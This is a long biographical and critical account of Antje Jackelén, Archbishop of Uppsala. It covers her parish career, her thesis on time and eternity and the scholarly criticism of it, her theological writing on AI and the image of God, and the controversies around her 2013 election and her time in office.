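# Antje Jackelén: from Lund theologian to Archbishop of Uppsala

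## Training, ordination and parish work, 1973 to 1999

Antje Jackelén (born 1955) is a German-born Lutheran theologian who led the Church of Sweden, the country's national church, as Archbishop of Uppsala from 2014 to 2022. She was the first woman to hold the office, which dates from 1164. Her academic field is systematic theology, which sets out and tests the content of a faith as a connected whole. Within it, she has written mostly about how theological and scientific accounts of the world bear on each other.

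The outline of her career, with the dates in Lund University's *Curriculum Vitae*, runs as follows:

- 1974–1979: studies theology at Bethel, Tübingen and Uppsala
- 1980: ordination as a priest for the Diocese of Stockholm
- 1980–1996: parish posts in the dioceses of Stockholm and Lund
- 1996–1999: doctoral student at Lund University; Doctor of Theology, 1999
- 1999–2001: at Lund, European director of a science-and-religion course programme run from Berkeley, California
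- 2001–2007: teaches at the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago; from 2003 also directs the Zygon Center for Religion and Science there
- 2007–2014: Bishop of Lund
- 2014–2022: Archbishop of Uppsala
- 2023 onwards: senior adviser at Lund University

### The Church of Sweden and its offices

Until 2000 the Church of Sweden was a state church, and the government appointed its bishops. Jackelén did all her parish work in that period. Sweden has a reputation as one of the most secularised countries in the world, as *Faith Matters*, Deutsche Welle's 2016 documentary about her, notes, yet most Swedes have remained members of the church. Her successor as archbishop, Martin Modéus, told Yerkey (2022) that more than half the population still belonged, although membership had fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year for a couple of decades.

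A much disputed decision in 1958 opened the priesthood to women. Bishops ordained the first three on Palm Sunday 1960, one of them in Stockholm, the diocese Jackelén joined twenty years later. The dispute continued for decades, and when the church chose Jackelén as archbishop, the religion scholar Christer Hedin called the choice "a sort of endpoint to the issue of women priests" in Nordstjernan's *Sweden's first female archbishop*.

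Jackelén (2021) explained how the Church of Sweden governs itself to an assembly of German Catholics who were debating reform of their own church. *Den Synodalen Weg mutig weitergehen* described two lines of responsibility, one episcopal and one synodal. The episcopal line consists of the bishops, priests and deacons. In each diocese, the priests and deacons elect the bishop together with an equal number of lay people, and the archbishop then consecrates the new bishop in Uppsala. In the synodal line, church members vote directly for representatives in the parish, the diocese and the national assembly, the General Synod.

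Every diocese has a supervisory chapter and a board that promotes church life. The bishop chairs both, and clergy and laity sit on them on equal terms. At national level, the archbishop chairs a board, and the synod elects its other fourteen members.

Bishops have limited formal power in this arrangement. They must attend the General Synod and may speak and make proposals there, but they cannot vote, even in committee, so they have to persuade. They have more power over doctrine. The synod cannot decide a doctrinal question until it has heard from a commission of all fourteen bishops and eight theologians chosen by the synod, and there is also what Jackelén called a kind of veto.

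The archbishop is first among equals and does not command the other bishops. At a public interview in Lund in early 2014, Jackelén, then archbishop-elect, said her job would be to lead and organise the church's work, chair its board and, most important, represent it at home and abroad. Dubbink reported her answer for the Lund student paper in *Archbishop to-be was once an exchange student in Sweden*.

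### From Westphalia to Uppsala

Jackelén comes from Herdecke, a small town on the Ruhr in Westphalia, and finished school in 1973 at the municipal Gymnasium in nearby Wetter. She has said little in public about her childhood. In *Antje Jackelén som teolog*, a long and mostly critical Swedish article on her theology, Brogren (2014) reasonably infers from her home town that she grew up in the Protestant parish of Herdecke. The parish belongs to the Evangelical Church of Westphalia, a united Protestant church in which elected presbyteries run the congregations under synods, and there are no bishops in the Swedish sense. Brogren finds it ironic that someone from such a church should become a bishop in one that defines itself as both Lutheran and episcopal. But by Jackelén's own description, half of the Swedish system is synodal too, which makes the irony weaker than it seems.

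Before university, she worked for a year in boarding houses in Switzerland, at Kastanienbaum near Lucerne and in Lausanne. In 1974 she moved to Bethel, a district of Bielefeld with a large complex of Protestant charitable institutions, and worked by the hour in its care facilities. Lund University's *Curriculum Vitae* in Swedish dates these jobs to 1974 and 1975. She also began studying theology in 1974 at the Kirchliche Hochschule, Bethel's church-run college, so she seems to have combined work and study. A scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national foundation for gifted students, supported her until 1979, including her first years in Sweden.

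From Bethel she went to the University of Tübingen, a major centre of German theology with two theological faculties, one Protestant and one Catholic. By Brogren's count, they have about thirty chairs between them. Brogren presumes that the Protestant theologians Eberhard Jüngel and Ingolf Dalferth taught her there, and perhaps the Catholic Hans Küng. All three appear in her later doctoral thesis.

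The sources disagree about when she made this move. Brogren dates it to 1977 and suggests she changed colleges because Bethel could not yet award degrees. That may be why she moved, but the date must be wrong, because she was in Sweden by the summer of 1977. Her CV lists Bethel and Tübingen together under 1974 to 1977, which allows time for her to have studied at both.

Jackelén came to Sweden at 22 on a student exchange. In *A Christian voice in the public debate*, an Uppsala University interview from her first year as archbishop, she recalled arriving with hardly any Swedish and spending four weeks at the university's international summer school. She learned the language there, took a course in archaeology and learned to read the runestones in the university park.

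She had not planned to emigrate. During the exchange she met her future husband, a fellow theology student who was also German, and they both stayed in Sweden. Dubbink and Deutsche Welle give the same account, and neither suggests that the Church of Sweden had attracted her there or that she was dissatisfied with the church in Germany.

In an interview that Nordstjernan summarised, Jackelén said she had wanted to study theology and had not spoken of becoming a priest, but over time "the call and the conviction grew". She took her theology degree at Uppsala in 1979. Lars Carlzon, the Bishop of Stockholm, ordained her in January 1980, two and a half years after the summer course.

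Swedish has since become Jackelén's working language. She told the audience in Lund in 2014 that she usually prays in Swedish too, because the language around a person shapes even prayer. In 2021 she began her speech to the German Catholics by asking them to forgive her for searching for words, since after almost forty years in Sweden and six in the United States, German no longer came to her first.

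### Four parishes

The Swedish titles of Jackelén's posts are more exact than the English translations, which turn nearly all of them into some kind of "pastor". An *adjunkt* is an assistant priest, usually at the start of a career. A *komminister* holds a regular post as a parish priest. The *kyrkoherde* ranks above both, leads the parish and is responsible for its clergy and staff. All of them take services, prepare young people for confirmation, and baptise, marry and bury. Until 1991 the parish offices of the state church also kept Sweden's population register, so for most of her time in parish work a parish was a branch of public administration as well as a congregation.

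She served as an *adjunkt* first in Österhaninge, south of Stockholm, in 1980 and 1981, and then in Tyresö, a suburb south-east of the city, from 1982 to 1988. Some accounts date the start of the Tyresö post to 1981, but the dates here come from her own CV.

In 1988 Jackelén moved to Gårdstånga, in the countryside north-east of Lund in the far south of Sweden, and stayed until 1994. Gårdstånga was a *pastorat*, which Church of Sweden's *Curriculum Vitae* explains as a group of parishes. She was *komminister* there and for a time also acting *kyrkoherde*. The church's English version omits "acting" and calls her "pastor and senior pastor", but the Swedish text includes the word and lists no permanent appointment as *kyrkoherde*. Her last parish post was a part-time acting one at Lund Cathedral in 1995 and 1996.

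She rose slowly through the parish ranks, but at Gårdstånga she was clearly preparing for more responsibility. She took a leadership course for women in 1989–90 and the diocese's management training for head priests in 1992–93. From 1990 to 1994 she also supervised future priests on their parish placements, and from 1992 she lectured occasionally at the pastoral institute in Lund, where candidates completed their preparation for ordination. In 1994 she joined a group that advised the Diocese of Lund on further training for its clergy, and in 1996 she and three colleagues published a short report on the subject.

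Her interest in science goes back to the same years. The earliest article in *Publikationer*, Church of Sweden's list of her writings, is a three-page piece published in a Swedish church periodical in 1988. "Between Athens and Jerusalem", as its title translates, deals with a conference on natural science and theology. The following year she joined the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology, where she held various offices from 1994. In 1996 she published an essay in German on the conversation between theology and the sciences in the yearbook of a European society of women theologians. She had been a priest for eight years before she published anything on science, and for sixteen before she became a full-time doctoral student.

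### The doctorate and its four versions

Jackelén enrolled at Lund in 1996, at about 41, to work on time and eternity in church texts, theology and physics. Her supervisor was Werner Jeanrond, a German Catholic who had become professor of systematic theology at Lund the year before. Brogren thinks Jeanrond's arrival mattered because analytic philosophy had set the standards for Swedish theologians for decades, and continental philosophy of the kind Jackelén knew from Germany had little standing. Ingemar Hedenius, a leading analytic philosopher, had argued for closing the theological faculties. Jeanrond had taken his own doctorate in Chicago under the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whose work on time and narrative became important to her thesis. Brogren thinks the continental influence made her work vaguer, but Jeanrond's arrival helps to explain how a theologian with her training could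 write the thesis she wanted in Sweden, and in German.

She published steadily while writing her dissertation. In a 1997 article in the main Swedish theological quarterly, she asked whether the loss of eternity was a cause of people's chronic shortage of time. In 1998 she co-wrote a small book on the Christian creed with Jeanrond and four others.

Jackelén defended her thesis, *Zeit und Ewigkeit* (1999), in Lund on 19 April 1999. In Sweden, an outside scholar called the opponent examines the thesis in public, and a committee then decides whether it passes. Jackelén's opponent was Pierre Bühler, a systematic theologian from Zürich. The committee, made up of a professor of English literature from Lund, a philosopher of religion from Copenhagen and a theologian from Oslo, passed the thesis unanimously. Brogren supposes that the discussion was in German, which he writes was the first language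 of the candidate, supervisor and opponent. The university's catalogue lists Jackelén as the publisher and gives her address as a country rectory outside Lund.

The thesis then appeared in three more versions, and writers on her work do not always say which one they mean.

| Year | Title | Language | Publisher | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | *Zeit und Ewigkeit* (doctoral thesis) | German | Lund University | 284 |
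| 2000 | *Tidsinställningar* | Swedish | Arcus, Lund | 205 |
| 2002 | *Zeit und Ewigkeit* | German | Neukirchener Verlag | 342 |
| 2005 | *Time and Eternity* | English | Templeton Foundation Press | 345 |

The Swedish book is a shorter, heavily reworked version of the thesis for a popular audience, which Jackelén wrote with a grant from the church's research council. Its title is a pun that can mean both "time settings" and "attitudes to time". Library cataloguers describe the German edition, *Zeit und Ewigkeit* (2002), as expanded. Page counts are a poor guide to how much she added, because the 1999 thesis came out in plain A4 format. This edition causes most of the confusion over dates. The International Society for Science and Religion's *Archbishop Antje Jackelén*, for instance, dates the German book to 2002, which is correct for the publisher's edition but three years after the thesis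 that earned her the doctorate.

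## Time, eternity and science: the Lund thesis and the Chicago years

In her thesis, Jackelén examined what a Christian can reasonably believe about time after modern physics. She thought most theologians still took Newton's picture of time for granted, long after physicists had given it up. In her summary of the thesis, she explains that she focused on how time and eternity relate to each other instead of starting from a definition of either.

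The four chapters of the thesis cover hymns; the Bible and theology; physics; and a theology of time that draws on the other three. Much of the criticism concerns the English edition, *Time and Eternity*, which four scholars discussed in a December 2009 symposium in *Zygon*, an American journal of religion and science. Jackelén, by then a bishop, did not reply in the symposium.

### Time in the hymnals

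Jackelén took from Ricoeur the idea that nobody can describe time directly and that people make sense of it by telling stories. She treated hymns as such stories because she thought they often reveal more of what a church thinks and feels than its theologians' books do. She used two German hymnals (one Protestant, one Catholic), two Swedish and two Australian, as Meisinger (2009) notes in *The Rhythm of God's Eternal Music*. All six appeared between 1975 and 1995.

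The hymn books together contain 3,146 hymns, according to Brogren. Jackelén searched them for words that point to time or to eternity, counted each word and calculated its share of the total. She found that eternity had become less prominent. In the older hymns, human life is a prelude to eternity, which is what really matters, while in the newer ones eternity serves mainly to make the present worth living.

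She links this change to the modern feeling of never having enough time. Following the German writer Marianne Gronemeyer, she calls the modern person *Homo accelerandus*, someone who has lost eternity and therefore has to hurry.

The count supports the first claim much better than the second. Byrne (2009), in *Theological Methodology, Classical Theism, and “Lived Time”*, accepts that talk of eternity has receded, but notes that clergy and church officials often choose the hymns, and that some mean nothing to the people who have to sing them. Brogren adds that by the 1990s many congregations were singing praise songs and Taizé chants from photocopies, and that these songs presuppose an eternity beyond time. The older hymns in these books are also only the ones that late twentieth-century editors decided to keep. Showing a link between hymns and stress would require evidence about how people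 live, which hymnals don't contain.

### Three ways to relate time to eternity

Jackelén argues in her second chapter that for the biblical writers a time is always the time of something, such as a harvest, a festival or a reign, and that they do not discuss time in the abstract. She also rejects the familiar contrast between linear and cyclical time, and criticises the Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad for seeing only linear time. Brogren objects that the returning seasons and the span from creation to fulfilment are different things that share a word. He has a point, but it does not justify von Rad's reading, since a text can contain both.

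She then distinguishes three models of time and eternity, which Jackelén (2006), in *A Relativistic Eschatology*, sets out more briefly than the book does.

In the *ontological* model, eternity is a different kind of thing from time. For Augustine, its classic author, eternity is perfectly stable and everything in it is simultaneous, while time is always passing and exists only in the mind, as memory, attention and expectation. The model is clear, but it places every moment of history equally far from eternity.

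In the *quantitative* model, eternity is endless time. The Swiss theologian Oscar Cullmann defended it in 1946, describing time as a slightly rising line and each finite period as a part of God's infinite time. This makes it easy to see how God can act in history and why people should work for a better world. But it also reduces eternity to time and makes God one more being within it. Jackelén thinks Cullmann mistook Newton's absolute time, mixed with a belief in progress, for the teaching of the Bible.

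Jackelén prefers the *eschatological* model, which she takes largely from Ingolf Dalferth. Eschatology is Christian teaching about the last things and God's promised future. The model's important distinction is between old time and new time. New time has already begun with Christ but is not yet complete, so believers share in eternal life but still die. She admits that this model is less clear than the other two.

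Her case against eternity as mere timelessness has five steps:

1. God's self-revelation took place in particular events in time.
2. If eternity is only the absence of time, God relates to the temporal world only by contrast with it, and people can touch eternity only in rare moments of inner vision.
3. Faith then has little to do with the body, society or the physical world, and it becomes hard to motivate anyone to struggle for better times.
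4. The New Testament, however, treats eternal life as something in which believers already take part.
5. Eternity must therefore have a positive relation to time, and timelessness cannot be the whole of it.

Jackelén regards timelessness as one aspect of God's eternity, but not the only one. In *The Trinity, Timelessness and Temporality*, Verhoef quotes her use of Dalferth's formula, in which God is the timeless ground of everything, accompanies all creatures in their many different times, and lived one particular lifetime in Jesus.

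The third step is the weakest, and Jackelén partly concedes this. In a note to the 2006 essay, she writes that Augustine's emphasis on love and the social thought of his *City of God* seem to count against it. His model can lead people to withdraw from the world, but it need not. The second step is also disputed. Verhoef cites the philosopher Paul Helm, who compares God's eternal will to someone setting the timer on a heating system, a single act with effects at many different times. Verhoef does not think this gives God a real relationship with creatures, but Helm's comparison makes it harder to argue that a timeless God could not act in the world at all.

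Jackelén argues against a strict dualism of time and eternity on the grounds that time consists of relations. A time belongs to events, to a life or, in physics, to a frame of reference. If so, nobody can understand time as a closed realm, sealed off from eternity. She calls eternity the "other" of time, an expression she develops from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. An "other" has to differ from time, which rules out Cullmann's idea of eternity as an endless line, but it also has to relate to time, which rules out complete separation.

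She blames the dualism on the "theistic" idea of a God who is absolute and static. Byrne thinks the blame is misplaced. He points out that the doctrine of the Trinity is about relations, and that Thomas Aquinas, who taught that God is timeless, also taught that no human concept captures what God is. Byrne traces the static God to early modern philosophy and says later readers projected this idea back onto the Middle Ages. His correction does not refute her own proposal, but it makes the proposal less of a break with tradition than she suggests.

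### Physics and the theology of time

Newton held that time flows evenly whatever happens in it. The third chapter compares this view with the letters between Leibniz and Newton's defender Samuel Clarke, in which physics and ideas about God are hard to separate. Jackelén then discusses relativity, quantum theory, cosmology, thermodynamics and chaos theory. She concludes that physics now supports the idea that time is relational, multiple and open. Time "does not march; it prefers to dance", she writes, and the dance becomes the book's main image.

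Readers with scientific training mostly praised this chapter and corrected details. Brogren asked a friend, Allan Emrén, to check the Swedish version. Emrén called it a very good summary of relativity and quantum physics, but objected to the statement that quantum theory applies only at subatomic scale. He was right, since liquid helium shows quantum effects in bulk. In *There's More to Time than Ticking Away*, the physicist Raman (2009) questions her remark that people took the growth of entropy, roughly disorder, as proof that time has a direction. He thinks people already experienced the direction, and physicists then explained it by irreversible processes.

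In the last chapter Jackelén tries to build a theology on these results. She turns first to the Trinity, since theologians describe its three persons as existing only in relation to one another. She concludes that this helps to show *that* time is relational, but not *how*. Some theologians assign past, present and future to different persons of the Trinity, which she finds more or less arbitrary. She also tries modelling the incarnation with complex numbers, putting the created world on the real axis and the spiritual world on the imaginary one. Raman likes the picture but points out that nobody can measure anything on it, and that negative values would have no meaning.

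The remaining subject is eschatology, where Jackelén thinks a theologian can say most about time. She concludes that there is no single valid concept of time, and that people come close to understanding time only by living it and telling of it. Brogren finds this a meagre result for so much work.

A more serious difficulty is that "relational", the book's key word, has several meanings. In relativity it means that measured durations depend on a frame of reference. In the Bible it means that a time belongs to what fills it, and in theology it means a bond between persons. In 2006 Jackelén warned against treating similar-looking ideas in physics and theology as the same, such as quantum entanglement and the Trinity, and her warning also applies to her own use of "relational".

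### Futurum and adventus

Jackelén distinguishes two kinds of future. *Futurum* extends what people already know, as in a forecast, a trend or a plan. *Adventus* comes toward us, which in Christian terms means from God. People cannot calculate *adventus* from the present and can only receive a promise of it.

The distinction is already in the book. Raman quotes a passage on two kinds of future, one that results from past and present and one that comes from what is ahead, and Verhoef quotes Jackelén's conclusion that the future consists of "future and advent". Meisinger uses the Latin pair when he summarises the book, and Jackelén uses it herself in the 2006 essay. Her summary of the 1999 thesis mentions only the related tension between "already" and "not yet". Jürgen Moltmann and others had used the pair in German theology before her.

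In 2006 she used it against two physicists who had written about the end of the universe. Frank Tipler expected computers of the far future to resurrect the dead as exact simulations. Freeman Dyson imagined life continuing indefinitely in clouds of interstellar dust that exchange information. Jackelén argues that both extrapolate, while Christian hope rests on a promise. They describe how intelligence might survive, whereas the Bible is more about the end of evil than the end of the world. She accepts that science has to extrapolate, but she thinks extrapolation leaves out any future that is really new.

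### Relativity and the block universe

The 2006 essay began as a paper for a conference in Oxford the year before, "Einstein, God and Time". Its argument from physics starts from the fact that relativity allows no universal "now". Suppose that two lamps stand one light-second apart, about 300,000 kilometres, and flash at the same moment for an observer at rest between them. A second observer moves along the line between the lamps at 0.6 of the speed of light. For this observer, the time between the flashes is

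Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here Δt is 0, Δx/c is 1 second and v/c is 0.6, so γ is 1.25 and Δt′ = 1.25 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.75 seconds. The minus sign means the lamp farther along in the direction of travel flashes 0.75 seconds before the other. Someone travelling the other way at the same speed finds the opposite order. Each observer has already allowed for the time light takes to arrive, so that does not explain the difference.

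So whether the flashes were simultaneous depends on the observer. Jackelén calls this the "decentering of the present" and takes it as a reason to prefer a model that allows multiple times to one that places every event on a single timeline.

Some philosophers go further and conclude that we live in a block universe, in which past, present and future are equally real. The lamps prove this only if one also assumes that whatever is simultaneous with any observer is real for everyone. A defender of an open future can reject that assumption and say that an event is settled, at a given place and moment, only if it could already have had an effect there. Neither flash can affect the other within the three quarters of a second, and all observers agree on the order of two events when one can affect the other. The example therefore rules out a single present that moves forward across the whole universe,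 but it does not show whether the future is open.

Jackelén holds that time is real "yet 'different'", and hopes this might bring defenders of the block universe and of flowing time closer together. She does not side with the block universe, nor does she accept flowing time uncritically. But she does not say whether future events already exist, which is what the two camps disagree about. She relies on quantum theory for the openness of the future, but only some interpretations of the theory leave the future undetermined.

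Physics may even support the view she opposes, that God is timeless. Verhoef places her among those who think the passage of time is real, and notes that a timeless God fits more easily with the opposite theory, which people have often used relativity to support. Theologians who reject Newton's view of time can still agree with Augustine that God is timeless. Her case for the eschatological model therefore has to rest mostly on theological reasons.

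The essay ends with the example of a woman in El Salvador who earns 29 cents for sewing a shirt that sells for $45 in the United States. Jackelén argues that any account of the world's future that leaves her out is incomplete, however well it fits relativity.

### Method and "lived time"

Jackelén follows the theological method of correlation, in which faith and other kinds of knowledge are used to question and correct each other. Byrne thinks she does this carefully and that her attention to language is the book's great strength. But he denies that theology and science need each other equally. In his view, theology risks becoming obsolete if it ignores science, while most scientists never need a theologian. He says she exaggerates when she writes that the sciences depend on theological expertise to examine cases where science turns into a religion. Meisinger, by contrast, would ask more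 of scientists than she does, including attention to how religion has influenced their theories.

Byrne also asks whether the physics distracts from time as people experience it. Nobody feels time as Newton or Einstein described it, and it passes differently for a hostage, a small child or someone who is dying. A study of "lived time" would need literature, worship and psychology at least as much as relativity. Jackelén says that time is lived and narrated, and her chapter on hymns partly explores this, but Byrne thinks she could have gone further. He also recommends Buddhist thought on time. Raman notes that her image of God as lord of the dance has an old Hindu counterpart in Nataraja, the dancing Shiva.

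The other contributor, Albright (2009), is a physicist who was then teaching at her former seminary. In *Time and Eternity*, he finds that the scientific ideas give the book a coherent framework.

### Chicago

Jackelén taught systematic theology as well as religion and science at the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago, which trains clergy for the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. She was an assistant professor in 2002 and an associate professor by 2006. From 2003 she also directed the Zygon Center, which promoted research, teaching and public discussion on religion and science. In 2004 she published *The Dialogue Between Science and Religion*, which the Church of Sweden lists as the proceedings of a conference at Goshen.

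She also wrote two shorter articles on related themes. In the first, from 2005, she replied to the American philosopher John Caiazza, who had argued that technology now does more than scientific theory to push religion aside, a process he called techno-secularism. The second, "An Intellectually Honest Theology", appeared in 2008, after she had returned to Sweden.

### Techno sapiens and the image of God

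Her first substantial treatment of artificial intelligence was a talk in Tartu, Estonia, in May 2001. *The Image of God as Techno Sapiens* (Jackelén, 2002), the version published in *Zygon*, asks whether it would still make sense to say that God created human beings in the divine image (*imago Dei*) if they merged with machines or gave way to them. She did not think the answer depended on whether forecasts came true, such as Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely believe them. The idea was already affecting how people thought about themselves, which was reason enough to ask the question.

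She distinguishes three aims of implants in the brain and nerves: to repair injuries, to correct conditions present from birth, and to improve healthy people. The third is the most controversial, but the second is also difficult, since many deaf people would not welcome a world without deafness.

She finds no conflict in principle between technological evolution and the image of God, for two main reasons. First, technology helps blind people see, deaf people hear and lame people walk, which the Gospel of Matthew lists among the signs of the Messiah. Second, theologians have long located the image in reason, morality or self-consciousness, so a biological body does not seem essential to it.

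But Matthew's list ends with good news for the poor, and here she is less confident. She read a magazine report on twelve people with advanced implants. Ten were men or boys, and their implants were all successful. One of the two women had become depressed after doctors put electrodes in her brain. Jackelén allows that this may be a coincidence, but she wants to know who will benefit from the technology and who will pay for it.

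She also insists on two differences. Scientists and theologians agree that human beings are flawed, but scientists conclude that people need improvement, and theologians that they need forgiveness and transformation. An implant might give someone a perfect memory of a wrong they had done, but not forgiveness for it. The second difference is between immortality and resurrection. A personality copied onto a machine would go on as it was, whereas resurrection means new life from God after a real death. This applies the earlier contrast between *futurum* and *adventus* to a single person.

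In the thesis, Jackelén denies that people have an immortal soul and suggests that God's memory preserves who they are. Brogren reports that she compares this memory to a computer's, which brings her account of resurrection unexpectedly close to one based on a machine. The difference must then be that God does the remembering, and she says that a person's identity after death depends on their relation to God.

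Jackelén asks what would count as the image of God in a machine, or in a person who was partly machine. She names two crucial marks, the capacity for relationships and a creativity that often comes from imperfection. The Chicago theologian Philip Hefner had described human beings as "created co-creators", and she asks whether techno sapiens would forget that it was created and become a self-designed engineer. She also doubts whether such a being could combine worship, work and play as human beings do. She acknowledges that she leaves most of these questions open.

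In *Creating in Our Own Image*, published in the same issue, Herzfeld (2002) sorts interpretations of the image of God into three groups: it is a property such as intelligence, a function that people perform, or a relationship. She argues that AI researchers have understood the likeness between humans and computers in the same three ways. She favours the relational interpretation as a basis for human dignity and a guide for AI research. Jackelén also values relationships, but she does not use them to exclude the other interpretations. Her claim that nothing in principle stands in the way of techno sapiens depends on the older idea that the image lies in the mind. By 2006 she gave the body more weight. In the essay on relativity, she criticises "cybernetic immortality" for ignoring how much being a finite body matters to human identity.

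## Bishop of Lund and Archbishop of Uppsala, 2007 to 2022

### Two elections

The Diocese of Lund elected Jackelén as its bishop on 17 October 2006, while she was still teaching in Chicago. ELCA (2006), the news service of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, gave 1 April 2007 as her starting date, and Archbishop Anders Wejryd consecrated her in Uppsala two weeks later. She was the third woman bishop in the Church of Sweden. The government had appointed the first two, Christina Odenberg in Lund in 1997 and Caroline Krook in Stockholm in 1998, so Jackelén was the first woman the church itself had elected bishop.

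She later told Uppsala University that without her years in Chicago she would probably not have dared to stand. When she published an article soon after arriving in Chicago, one colleague after another congratulated her and called it wonderful for all of them. She contrasted this with the Law of Jante, the Scandinavian rule that nobody should think they are anything special.

Jackelén chose *Gud är större* ("God is greater") as her bishop's motto. UEPAL (2021), a union of Protestant churches in Alsace and Lorraine, traces it to the First Letter of John, where the writer tells his readers that if their heart condemns them, God is greater than their heart. The verse is about guilt and comfort, but her critics later gave the motto a very different meaning.

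Jackelén won the election for archbishop on 15 October 2013 with more than half the votes, according to the preliminary count in the Church of Sweden's *Bishop Antje Jackelén elected Archbishop* (2013).

| Candidate | Post | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antje Jackelén | Bishop of Lund | 174 | 55.9% |
| Ragnar Persenius | Bishop of Uppsala | 103 | 33.1% |
| Cristina Grenholm | Church secretary, central church office | 22 | 7.1% |
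| Johan Dalman | Dean in Strängnäs | 9 | 2.9% |
| Per Eckerdal | Bishop of Gothenburg | 2 | 0.6% |

The voters were the members of the church's central board and of the boards and chapters of all the dioceses. Priests, deacons and lay electors in Uppsala also voted, because the archbishop is bishop for the area around the city, but each of their ballots counted as a tenth of a vote. There were at most 325 votes, 67 of them from Uppsala.

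### The virgin birth

During the campaign, Jackelén told the Christian newspaper *Dagen* that the virgin birth was a mythological term used to explain something unique, and that people who treated it as a biological matter had missed the point. She also complained to the church newspaper *Kyrkans Tidning* that the virgin birth had become "something of a faith test". She added that many cultures had used stories of a virgin birth to show that a person was important.

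Critics took her to deny the virgin birth. Anglican Ink ran the headline *Belief in the Virgin Birth an optional extra, new Swedish archbishop declares* (2013), though the article does not quote her saying this. Patheos' *When a bishop does not believe the Creed* went further and asked whether she stayed silent when her congregation reached the words "born of the Virgin Mary".

Martin Lembke, a theologian at Lund, asked Jackelén in an open letter in *Svenska Dagbladet* whether she believed that Jesus was born of a virgin. Lindell (2013) covered the exchange for the French magazine *La Vie*. In her published reply of 23 October, Jackelén denied that she had refused to accept the virgin birth. She said she had wanted to point out that people lose sight of the story's meaning if they reduce it to biology. In her view, both reading the story strictly literally and rejecting it as scientifically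 impossible missed the theological tradition. She added that nobody should obscure the mystery of the incarnation or make it less than unique.

Lembke answered five days later that Jackelén had still not replied to his question. He argued that either Mary had had sex before she gave birth to Jesus or she had not, and that saying which was more likely did not reduce faith to biology.

He was right about that. Jackelén's statements concern the meaning of the story, and someone could agree with all of them whether or not they thought the event took place. So her critics also had no grounds for saying that she denied it. She may have declined to answer because she objected to the test, but she was about to lead a church that recites the creed, and people could reasonably want an answer.

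### "Same God" and "truer picture"

The second dispute began on 1 October 2013, when church officials asked the candidates in front of the press whether Jesus gives a truer picture of God than Muhammad. According to Middle East Forum's *Swedish Archbishop*, a hostile opinion piece, only Persenius gave a plain yes. Jackelén said that a yes or no could not cover the whole question of how religions relate to one another. She also said it was obvious to her that Christians, Muslims and Jews worship the same God.

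But people can worship the same God without their pictures of God being equally true, just as two neighbours can describe the same woman and one of them can be wrong about her. Asking which description is truer only makes sense if both are about the same person. So a Christian can say that others worship the same God and still think Jesus gives the truer picture.

Some Christians also deny that Muslims and Christians worship the same God, because Muslims reject the Trinity and the belief that God became human in Jesus. But Jews reject both beliefs too, and few Christians conclude that Jews worship a different God.

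Jackelén had some reason to dislike the question, because it compares unlike things. Muslims regard Muhammad as a prophet who delivered a message, and do not look for a picture of God in his person. But her church teaches that God became human in Jesus, and it is hard to see how anyone could believe that and not think that Jesus shows God more truly than a prophet does. She could have objected to the wording and then said yes.

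The criticism came from newspapers and a theologian as well as from opponents of Islam. An article reproduced on Patheos reports that *Kyrkans Tidning* worried about Christ being pushed to the margins of the church, and that the large daily *Dagens Nyheter* told the candidates to show some theological backbone. The theologian Eva Hamberg resigned from the church's doctrinal commission, gave up the priesthood and left the church. According to Lindell, she told *Dagen* that secularisation had gone too far if the future archbishop could no longer accept the apostolic confession.

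Other critics pointed out that "God is greater" is a translation of *Allahu akbar* and suspected that Jackelén had chosen her motto for that reason. The political scientist Katarina Barrling later wrote that Jackelén had answered the question about Muhammad with those words. Jackelén (2025) says this is untrue in *Världens mest protestantiska land*, a review of Barrling's book of the same name. She accepts the Arabic translation but notes that the phrase comes from the Bible and that Christians have used it for centuries. It had been her motto since she was Bishop of Lund, long before anyone asked her about Muhammad.

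The Local's *Sweden's first female archbishop sworn in* (2014) describes online attacks on Jackelén by anti-Islamists in November 2013, and others on her beliefs and hairstyle. She told Swedish Radio she had not been prepared for such "spite and hatred".

### Acts and positions in office

As Bishop of Lund, Jackelén used her motto as the title of a 2011 pastoral letter to her diocese. In September 2012 she argued in a local newspaper for stronger social cohesion across the whole province. She also started an initiative called Social Cohesion in Malmö, the largest city in the diocese, and won a prize for it in 2014. The prize citation, which Lund University reproduces, described religious and cultural diversity as a resource for society.

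Sweden opened civil marriage to same-sex couples in May 2009. That July Jackelén wrote in *Svenska Dagbladet* that including more people did not make marriage worse, and in October the General Synod voted to hold such weddings in church. Opponents held that marriage joins a man and a woman. The synod let individual priests decline to officiate.

In December 2012 she published a video Christmas greeting about a nativity set from Bethlehem, in which a wall separated two of the Wise Men from Jesus. She compared the wall to Israel's security barrier and then removed it. Middle East Forum reports, with approval, that *Expressen* columnist Anna Ekström accused her of stirring up resentment towards Israeli Jews while ignoring the persecution of Christians in Muslim countries. A Church of Sweden publication list includes Jackelén's reply, published in *Expressen* on 3 January 2013 under a title that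 means "Walls disturb relationships".

Jackelén took office as archbishop in Uppsala Cathedral on 15 June 2014, with the king and queen present. She was the first archbishop born abroad since the twelfth century. In an interview published that day in *Svenska Dagbladet*, she called the climate a theological question to the highest degree. The bishops had issued a joint letter on climate change that year, asking church members and the Swedish state to set targets for cutting emissions and calling for binding international agreements. In a 2019 revision, they stressed the goals of the Paris Agreement. Jackelén thought the church also had a particular task in helping people with the fear and grief that climate change causes. That September she called the young activist Greta Thunberg prophetic.

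Pope Francis received Antje Jackelén at the Vatican on 4 May 2015. According to Vatican Radio (2015), she was the first woman archbishop to have an official papal audience. She spoke about *From Conflict to Communion*, a document that Catholics and Lutherans had written together to prepare for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation. *Pope Francis welcomes head of Lutheran Church of Sweden* (Hitchen, 2015) reported that the pope spoke of the need to work together for the poor.

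On 31 October 2016 Jackelén welcomed Pope Francis to Lund Cathedral for the service that opened the Reformation's 500th anniversary year. The president and general secretary of the Lutheran World Federation, which was founded in Lund in 1947 and includes most Lutheran churches, also attended. Beforehand, Jackelén told Vatican Radio (2016) that she hoped the visit would encourage the movement for Christian unity in many parts of the world. The visit did not settle the main disagreements. The Catholic Church still did not ordain women, so it did not recognise her ministry as a priest, and Catholics and Lutherans still could not ordinarily share communion.

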